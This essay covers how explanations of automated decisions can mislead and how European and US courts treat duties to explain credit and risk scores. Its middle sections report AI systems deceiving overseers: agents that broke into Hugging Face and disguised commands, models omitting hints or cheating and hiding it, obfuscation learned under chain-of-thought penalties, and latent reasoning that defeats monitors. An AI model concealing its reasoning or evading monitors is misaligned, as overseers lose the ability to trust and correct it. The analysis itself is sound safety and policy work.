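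In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, whereas a bank writing to an applicant who may sue wants one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose such an explanation, often undetectably, because a complicated model has no single true explanation to check the bank's against. For a common type of black-box model trained on a German credit data set, they found, for each person, more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the decision. On medical data, SHAP explanations of a model trained on random labels were hard to distinguish from those of a model that was 96% accurate.

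A bank's explanation of a decision is therefore poor evidence of whether it is hiding something, since methods chosen honestly also give different explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to test a system's decisions directly, and that a society unwilling to let companies choose how to explain their decisions would have to forbid black boxes for making them. A regulator could reduce this discretion by fixing the explanation method and the comparison case in advance, but the company would still choose the model, and two models that agree on an applicant can have quite different explanations.

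### Ignorance by choice

In Dye's model the chance of being informed is given, but in practice people can choose not to find out. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a study of whether AI models look up safety evidence when they don't have to, reviews psychological research on this choice. In some versions of the dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with another, players use uncertainty about the other person's payoff to excuse selfish choices while still appearing fair. Psychologists call this "moral wiggle room".

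A law that requires disclosure can give people a reason to stay ignorant. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find that a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless disclosure is mandatory. Where disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller ran a test and disliked the result, so the seller tests and publishes. Where the law makes sellers publish whatever they find, buyers can infer from a law-abiding seller's silence only that it didn't test, so they have no reason to think its product is worse than average. A duty to disclose test results therefore works much better if it comes with a duty to test.

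**A company that never reads its logs.** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg 2026), OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the incident. A company can evidently keep logs of what its systems do and still not know what they did. Nothing in this suggests that OpenAI avoided looking. Under the working test, this is a case where nobody can answer but access would help. The company's excuse weakens as the logs get easier to read and the reasons to read them get stronger. Once someone has complained, a company that neither reads its logs nor lets an inspector read them is concealing what they contain, because it could easily find out.

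In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings by US school districts, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta neither published the result nor pursued the research. A Meta spokesman, quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That would be a good reason to doubt the result, but also a reason to run a better study. If the filings are right, Meta concealed the result it had. But nobody has the findings of the research it didn't pursue, so no court can order their release.

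A company may pick an unreadable model when a readable one would do. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a more complex one on the same diabetes data. The two performed comparably and agreed on 94% of their predictions. If a bank with a similar choice picks the complex model, the working test correctly classes the resulting opacity as a lack of understanding. But the bank is responsible for its choice in a way it wouldn't be if no readable model had worked. Whether it deserves blame depends on its reasons, and if it compared the models before choosing, it should be able to produce the comparison.

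### When an AI system conceals something

A language model, like a company, may leave out relevant information. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants with foreign surnames more harshly, but its chain of thought mentions only defaults and income. The surname may affect the score through parts of the network that don't influence the model's stated reasons. If so, the model is not concealing the surname's effect, because it cannot report it. It resembles the shoppers who chose stockings by position and sincerely denied it. The bank, however, could find the effect by rerunning the applications with different surnames, so it can't claim ignorance for long.

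Under an intention criterion, a system conceals information only if it has the information, takes account of someone who might learn it, and leaves it out to stop them. This fits how people use the word "conceal" and explains why concealment is worse than inability. But intention is hard to establish, because people disagree about whether language models have intentions, and the most obvious place to look for one is the model's written reasoning, which the investigator has begun to doubt.

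By a behavioural criterion, an omission counts as concealment if it depends on whether the model's reasoning seems likely to be read. An investigator could give the model the same 100 applications twice, once with signs that a compliance officer will read its reasoning and once with signs that nobody will. She would first swap surnames to confirm that they affect the score equally in both conditions. If the model mentions surnames in 30 cases when it appears unobserved and in 5 when it appears observed, it is withholding something from the officer, regardless of its internal workings. If it mentions them in 5 cases each time, she has no evidence of concealment, and inability is a reasonable explanation.

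This test can mistake brevity for concealment. A model might write more briefly for a busy officer and drop every minor factor, so the investigator should check whether it drops harmless ones just as often. The test can also miss concealment if the model recognises both conditions as a test, or if it learned in training never to mention surnames and so leaves them out whoever is reading. In the second case, the omission may still depend on the reader who graded the model's reasoning during training.

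Hochberg uses a looser behavioural definition, under which concealed cheating is any cheating that a monitor detects less often than open cheating, "whatever the reason". This includes cheating that just happens to be hard to spot, so the definition is too broad for assigning blame, but it suits Hochberg's purpose of showing how training can produce concealment that nobody intended. Suppose a model can't solve a task honestly, and its developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and hiding brings a deduction of a tenth of the full reward. Open cheating then earns 0.2 of the reward on average and hidden cheating 0.6, before the deduction for cheating itself, so training favours hiding, without any assumption about the model's intentions.

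Concealment, like transparency, is relative to an observer. In the July incident, the evidence of concealment was unusually direct. Hochberg recounts that the agents wrongly believed the scorer of their test would audit their transcripts, considered ways to doctor the record, and disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. On almost any view of intention, they were trying to hide something from the scorer. But they discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, so they were not trying to hide it from whoever read that reasoning.

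The behavioural criterion is better for deciding whether to rely on a model's written reasoning. An overseer who finds that a model leaves out more when it expects a reader should stop treating its reasoning as a full record, and she doesn't need to know what the model intended to do this. Evidence of intention is still useful, because a model that hides things on purpose is more likely to find new ways to hide them when she blocks the old one.

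## Language models that write out their reasoning, and when they stop

Until recently, neural networks gave overseers no written reasoning. Anyone who wanted a reason for an output had to reconstruct one from outside with a method like SHAP. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, and other developers followed with their own reasoning models. A leading kind of AI system now recorded its work in plain language, much as MYCIN did when a doctor typed HOW, and overseeing a system by inspecting its reasoning looked possible again.

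MYCIN's record was necessarily true, but a reasoning model's may not be. The text influences the answer because the model reads it back as it writes. But other things may influence the answer too, and nothing forces the model to write them down.

### Why hard problems force reasoning into text

The main case for relying on a model's written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. The paper recommends automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

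Their argument depends on how these models are built. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, the model picks a word and adds it to the text, which goes back through the first layer to compute the next word. A result from a late layer can therefore get back to an early one only as text.

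Suppose a model with 60 layers has to work out what a borrower will owe after ten years, with a monthly fee that depends on that month's balance. This takes 120 steps, each using the result of the one before. If a layer can do about one step, the model can't get past the sixtieth month without writing down a balance and reading it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. They expect people to be able to read this reasoning by default, because models first learn to use language from human text.

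Some of the worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging research undetected, probably require long planning of this kind. Models also often write out reasoning when they don't need to. Monitors can use this reasoning too, but it is less dependable because a model could stop writing it out without becoming less capable.

Developers train chatbots to write things that people approve of, which affects their explanations as much as their answers. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the developer rewards only the final result, making the reasoning before it look innocent does not increase the reward.

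Good evidence shows that a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported tests in which a model had to continue work that already contained sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and it frequently reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought while presenting the work as benign. OpenAI found that monitors do far worse when they see only a model's actions and final outputs than when they read its chain of thought. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

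### Why the opportunity was fragile

Korbak and colleagues warned that all this might depend on how companies currently train their models. With much more reinforcement learning, the text could drift away from readable English, since rewarding correct answers doesn't keep it readable. A developer might also start grading the reasoning itself, for instance for being brief or inoffensive, and the model could learn to write whatever scores well. Even grading only the answers may affect the reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both. Models with a new architecture might not need text for long reasoning.

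They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. They also wanted developers to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model became harder to monitor during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version.

The paper presents monitoring as an addition to other safety work, and it allows for a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning makes a model behave much better. It takes no position on whether companies should show users the reasoning, and it leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

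### When the text leaves out what mattered

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought gives the real reasons for its answer. They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another was fake metadata containing the answer. After confirming that a model had used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

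| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned the hint, unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The last column covers more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

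The researchers thought that training on hard mathematics and programming problems might help, because the model would have to rely more on its written working. At first, the rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting rate. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, and much more training brought no further gain.

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Often they wrote a false justification instead. In one example, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

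Anthropic concluded that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes", but "hide" is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers did not vary whether anyone seemed to be reading, so they could not tell whether the omissions depended on an audience. The models also did not consistently omit the most incriminating hints, since Claude mentioned the unauthorised-access hints more often than hints in general. The models may simply have been unable to report the hint's effect, just as the shoppers who chose stockings could not report what had influenced them.

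The record was untrue, but the researchers knew what had changed the answer because they had introduced it themselves, and nobody was withholding anything. This failure is therefore different from both a lack of understanding and concealment. In ordinary use, a bank would have to test for such an influence.

Anthropic acknowledged that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. A model can pick up a hint with hardly any reasoning, so the argument about working memory does not apply. The results are therefore weak evidence against monitoring the chain of thought for crimes that require long planning. They are much stronger evidence against relying on it to protect the refused applicant, because a model can mark her down for a foreign surname as easily as it can use a hint. Discrimination is one of the kinds of misconduct that written reasoning is least likely to reveal.

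Similar omissions occur outside quizzes. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on tasks had tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and did not reliably report it when asked.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

All language models do some latent reasoning, since even a one-word answer requires computation in every layer. The argument about working memory assumes that they can't do much of it before they have to write something down.

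Some researchers have tried to remove that limit. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had a model skip the step of picking a word and feed the numbers from its last layer straight back into its first, so it could continue reasoning without producing anything for a person to read. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model that uses another approach, called recurrent depth, which runs the same layers repeatedly before the model produces each word. If the 60-layer model in the loan example ran 20 of its layers ten times, its effective depth would be 40 + 200 = 240 layers, enough to work through all 120 months without writing down any balances.

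In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about whether architectures like these would become dominant. But a model can get better at latent reasoning even without a new architecture, if training teaches it to do more useful computation in each layer.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models in the model's system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported in early September that safety researchers were worried because the model seemed to do less of its reasoning in text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Astra appeared to solve "hard competition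 math problems entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that it was "an even bigger deal" than the break-in at Hugging Face (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Some reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve its capabilities. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He and Greenblatt had signed the 2025 paper with Korbak.

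Both sides accept that Astra is harder to monitor, since OpenAI's own tests showed it, but they disagree about why. If rivals believe that OpenAI gained capability by giving up readable reasoning, they have a reason to give it up too, which is presumably the race that Pachocki feared. OpenAI's denial would be more convincing if an outside reviewer could confidentially check how it trained the model.

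AISI has since estimated how much Astra can do without written steps, using mathematics problems ranked by how long a person would need to solve them. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a student strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

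Other researchers reached similar figures. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks from different fields and found that, without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. This figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, going from 3 minutes to 30 would take more than three years. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

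Despite these numbers, Astra may not be able to plan 40 minutes' worth of misconduct without writing anything. Mathematics problems are short and self-contained, while an agent planning a theft would have to keep track of a changing situation. But the range of tasks for which a model must write down its reasoning has clearly shrunk, much faster than the people measuring it expected. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

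Unwritten reasoning is opacity from lack of understanding. OpenAI could record every activation in Astra as it solved a problem and hand the whole record to a regulator, and neither of them could read the solution in it. If OpenAI did give up readable reasoning on purpose, the opacity would be of the same kind, but the company would be responsible for it, like a bank that picks an unreadable model when a readable one would do. (OpenAI's practice of withholding the reasoning that Astra does write from its customers is concealment.)

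Korbak and colleagues mostly warned about choices that a developer could decline to make, such as grading the reasoning or adopting a new architecture. If OpenAI is right that nobody intended the change in Astra, a developer can avoid those choices and still end up with a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

### How well models can control what they write

A model may also write out its reasoning but omit whatever a monitor is looking for. In March 2026 this risk seemed fairly remote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to reason only in lower-case letters or to avoid a certain word.

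*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested thirteen reasoning models on instructions about what to write in their chains of thought, such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 5%. The models understood the instructions. They often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking an instruction, and then continued to break it.

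Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, by a factor of more than ten over the training of one small model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

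Whether a model can follow an odd instruction, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, is only a rough test of whether it can hide misconduct. A model that can't avoid the word might also be unable to plan a fraud without mentioning it. But hiding misconduct can be easier, because a genetics problem may call for the word at every step, while a model that has marked an applicant down for her surname has to leave out only one sentence.

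By December the evidence was less reassuring, as AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, which agrees with OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning. The two studies used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much models' control over their reasoning improved. AISI also had no data on how often models omit content like this in real use.

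Long written reasoning therefore protects monitoring in two ways. A model has to write at length to solve hard problems, and it has trouble controlling what it writes when it does. A model like Astra weakens both protections because it can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

A model that leaves something out because a researcher told it to is not concealing anything from the researcher. These tests show what models can do. Showing that they do it unprompted takes other evidence, and OpenAI has some. According to Phoenix, it found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they are told that a monitor is watching. Because that omission depends on an expected reader, it may meet the behavioural criterion for concealment. To confirm this, an investigator would have to check whether the agents drop incriminating details more often than harmless ones. More reassuringly,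 when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their written reasoning remained transparent, and the evaluator METR found no sign that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

### What happens when developers punish bad thoughts

A developer that reads a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought might want to penalise the model for writing it. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they trained a model heavily against a monitor that read its chain of thought, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

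A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up a shortcut, along with the reward it brings, or by still taking the shortcut but no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut is simple enough to take without writing about it, the second option keeps the reward, so training favours it.

The penalty on reasoning might work better against misconduct that requires long planning, because a model that needs to write out its plan will plan worse if it stops writing. But this advantage depends on how much the model can do without text, so such penalties are likely to become more harmful as latent reasoning improves.

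A penalty of this kind can also mislead the developer, because the most obvious measure improves. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in 30 of those 40. After the penalty, it takes a shortcut in 35 tasks and mentions it in only 10. An overseer who counted only the mentions would see them fall by two-thirds and might conclude that the model had become more honest. Finding the other 25 shortcuts requires examining what the model does.

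This failure is closer to concealment than the others described here. The model in OpenAI's experiment stopped revealing its plans because a reader had penalised it for them. That meets the behavioural criterion for concealment, whether or not the model intended to hide anything.

### Whether developers can keep the reasoning readable

A monitor that can't use the chain of thought has to rely on the model's actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In its simulated tests, recent models got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

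Developers may be able to make models easier to monitor by training them for it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training improved monitorability in a range of settings, including for models that had already become harder to monitor. It also links the improvement to more faithful reasoning. The paper focuses mainly on chains of thought that leave out the information needed to predict what a model will do, because even a perfect monitor can't recover missing information. The training is meant to restore this information, which a model learned to leave out in OpenAI's experiment with a penalty. The paper does not establish how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade the monitor, particularly as models need less text to reason.

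A developer can also use more computing power to get readable reasoning. OpenAI's earlier evaluations suggested that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Running the smaller model this way costs more. A bank that assesses a few thousand loan applications a day could probably afford the difference, but a company that serves a billion people would find it much more expensive, and customers who never see the raw reasoning would have little way of knowing what the extra spending had achieved.

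## Legal duties to explain when the reasoning is withheld

A court may order a company to reveal reasons it has kept secret. Such orders have been easier to get in the European Union since 2025. In the United States, a person's chances of learning the reasons depend mainly on whether the decision was about credit and whether a government body made it.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the most important European judgment on the duty to explain.

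CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The agency had already given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It challenged the order, arguing that any further information was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because CK still could not understand how it had arrived at her score and, at the very least, it had not justified telling her so little.

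CK still got no explanation after the judgment became final. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment. She sued again in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

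The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information the agency gave CK, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court observed that a right to information would be useless if companies could satisfy it with false information. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

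### What the agency had to explain

Three years later the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The words "actually applied" meant that the agency had to explain how it had reached the bad result on which the operator relied, and why that result differed from the good score produced by equal weighting. Explaining only the good score was not enough. If the agency had never shown her the profile it made for the operator, she could obtain that too, under her general right to see her data.

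The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, so the agency could not fulfil its duty by sending CK the formula on the expert's list. It also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. A bank that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty as one that uses a scorecard. The judges did not say how a company should explain a procedure that its own engineers cannot describe.

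They did suggest that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the refused applicant's bank turns down anyone with an estimated risk above 0.6, and her estimate is 0.8. The bank changes one item in her file at a time and reruns its model, which works equally well if the model is a network that nobody understands. Without the two defaults she would score 0.55, and with a domestic birthplace she would score 0.58. The bank could truthfully write that it would have approved her without the defaults. She would understand this, and anyone with black-box access could confirm it by resubmitting the altered file.

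A bank's letter to a rejected applicant might report one change that would have reversed the decision, but leave out that a different birthplace would also have reversed it. If the bank can choose which changes to report, it can choose ones that don't reflect badly on it. A regulator can largely prevent this by specifying which changes the bank must test.

### Secrets go to a court or regulator first

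Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a national legislature to settle the question in advance. Instead, a company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores probably would.

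This confidential review removes the main advantage of pleading secrecy, because someone outside the company can now assess the plea. A court might still side with the company and find that CK can learn which of her data counted against her, and roughly how much, without seeing the exact boundaries between scores. The law does not guarantee her any particular amount of detail beyond the explanation itself, but the company can no longer decide alone how much she gets.

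### The quarrel over a right to explanation

Lawyers were arguing about this part of the GDPR before it took effect. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would effectively create a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it contained no such right. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give before it has decided anything, from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision. In their reading, the binding articles required only the general kind, partly because they refer to the "envisaged consequences" of processing, which suggests information given in advance. The regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble.

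Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought this reading gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". They argued that information about a system's logic is meaningful if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A law that requires such information therefore gives people a right to an explanation, even if the right goes by another name.

The Court of Justice largely adopted this view. It reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people give their side and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It then used the preamble to interpret Article 15, and found that the article contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Because Article 15 is binding, the preamble's non-binding status no longer matters much.

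Wachter and colleagues were still correct that the regulation leaves many people out, because the right to an explanation covers only serious decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court's suggestion about varying the data also closely resembles the "counterfactual explanations" that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017. They recommended these partly because a company can provide them without having to explain its system's internal workings.

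### Who can check that an explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice avoided a direct answer. It pointed out that the general right of access lets her check whether her own data are correct, and it repeated that the explanation must describe what the agency really did. It did not adopt the expert's list of scores or any other way for her to check that the explanation does so.

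That leaves officials to check the agency's explanation. A judge or regulator who receives the actual scoring rule to assess a secrecy claim can compare it with what the agency told CK. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work, even when no one has claimed secrecy.

The weakness is that a company that sends a false but plausible explanation, and says nothing about trade secrets, does not have to hand anything over unless an authority asks. CK had grounds for suspicion only because her good score contradicted the refusal. A more careful company would have given a consistent explanation, and she would probably have had no reason to complain. The right works best for people who already have some evidence that something is wrong. Regulators can partly make up for this by inspecting explanations at random.

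### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

In Germany, people often could not find anyone who owed them an explanation. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. Blasek (2025) describes how the law let the bank and SCHUFA each refer a refused applicant to the other. The bank could not explain a score it had bought, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also ruled in 2014 that the weights in SCHUFA's formula and the groups it compared people with were trade secrets, which took priority over the applicant's interest in transparency.

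In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A refused applicant could then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the case, but only if she could show how much the lender had relied on the score, which she had no way of knowing.

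The Federal Court of Justice addressed the problem of proof on 21 October 2026, in four similar cases. One claimant had received a letter in 2023 with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across queries from the same bank, and that the letter did not explain the variation. The table also rated each type of data about him, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs.

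The judges held that a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. If a bank queries SCHUFA on Monday and refuses a loan on Tuesday, SCHUFA might point to evidence that the applicant earned too little for that loan under the bank's own rules. SCHUFA will often need the bank's help to do this, but as a regular supplier it can get that help much more easily than the applicant can. Six regional appeal courts had demanded more from claimants. The judges also rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

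If the score was decisive, the table was not a sufficient explanation. SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person. The general objection that this would reveal a trade secret failed because the Court of Justice had already required case-by-case balancing.

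SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The orders, quoted in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), set aside the parts of the Dresden appeal court's judgments that went against the company and send the cases back for a new hearing. Dresden had ordered disclosure without asking whether the scores had harmed the claimants. It must now examine that question for each score. It must also consider the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person concerned and never sends to a company. If that is true, no third party can have relied on it, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it under the GDPR.

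The claimants also have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. One was for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and the other was for the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is to a lender. Clearer wording will not make the second request succeed under the GDPR, because the judges held that the right of access does not cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. This is a serious gap, because a person can learn exactly how SCHUFA weighed her frequent changes of address but has no right under the GDPR to learn whether people who move often default more.

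Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but calls the rest of the ruling a dangerous turn. People can see how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that the right should let citizens question the systems that assess them, but that the judges have reduced it to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The criticism has some support in the wording of the GDPR, which requires companies to explain the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases" where the decision has serious effects. "At least" could allow a wider duty. On the other hand, people can already see the data SCHUFA holds on them and correct mistakes before they apply for anything. But they cannot learn which of several accurate but unfavorable facts to work on first, and someone planning to buy a house would find that information useful a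 year before a bank refuses the loan.

Hubrig argues that the ruling's conditions will apply to later scoring systems too, because the judges were interpreting the GDPR. This matters because SCHUFA began switching in spring 2026 to a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. The switch also weakens the old claim of secrecy, since SCHUFA evidently expects to stay in business while telling people more about how it scores them.

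### Secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. Someone who wants to know how a public body's algorithm judged them usually relies on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away a person's liberty or property. In two well-known cases about secret scores, courts reached quite different results.

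Eric Loomis was accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him at high risk of offending again. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

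In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that COMPAS drew on his criminal record and his own answers, both of which he could check, and that the judge had other sufficient reasons for the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS scores, provided that the scores were not decisive and the report came with written warnings. The warnings must state, among other things, that the tool's developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it classified minority offenders unfairly.

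Checking the inputs would not have helped Loomis if the fault lay in the weights. If a tool counts an unstable address as heavily as a previous violent offence, the score could be badly wrong even when every answer on the form is correct. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who has been told to be cautious still doesn't know whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges meaningfully more sceptical.

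In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the Wisconsin court's own limited understanding of the COMPAS tool was a significant problem in the case. She noted that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and that they had refused to let its maker file a brief. A judge could have ordered a confidential review, much as European judges must now do, which would have kept the method from competitors.

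Teachers in Houston did better in a lawsuit a year later. Their school district used a statistical model called EVAAS, owned by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The district did not have the formula and never checked the scores. During the lawsuit, SAS gave the teachers' expert limited access to its code, but the expert could not reproduce the scores.

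In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial. He pointed out that a typing error or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher would have no way to find out. He drew on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so nobody could retest them. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores, and the district had treated this as a reason not to correct individual mistakes promptly.

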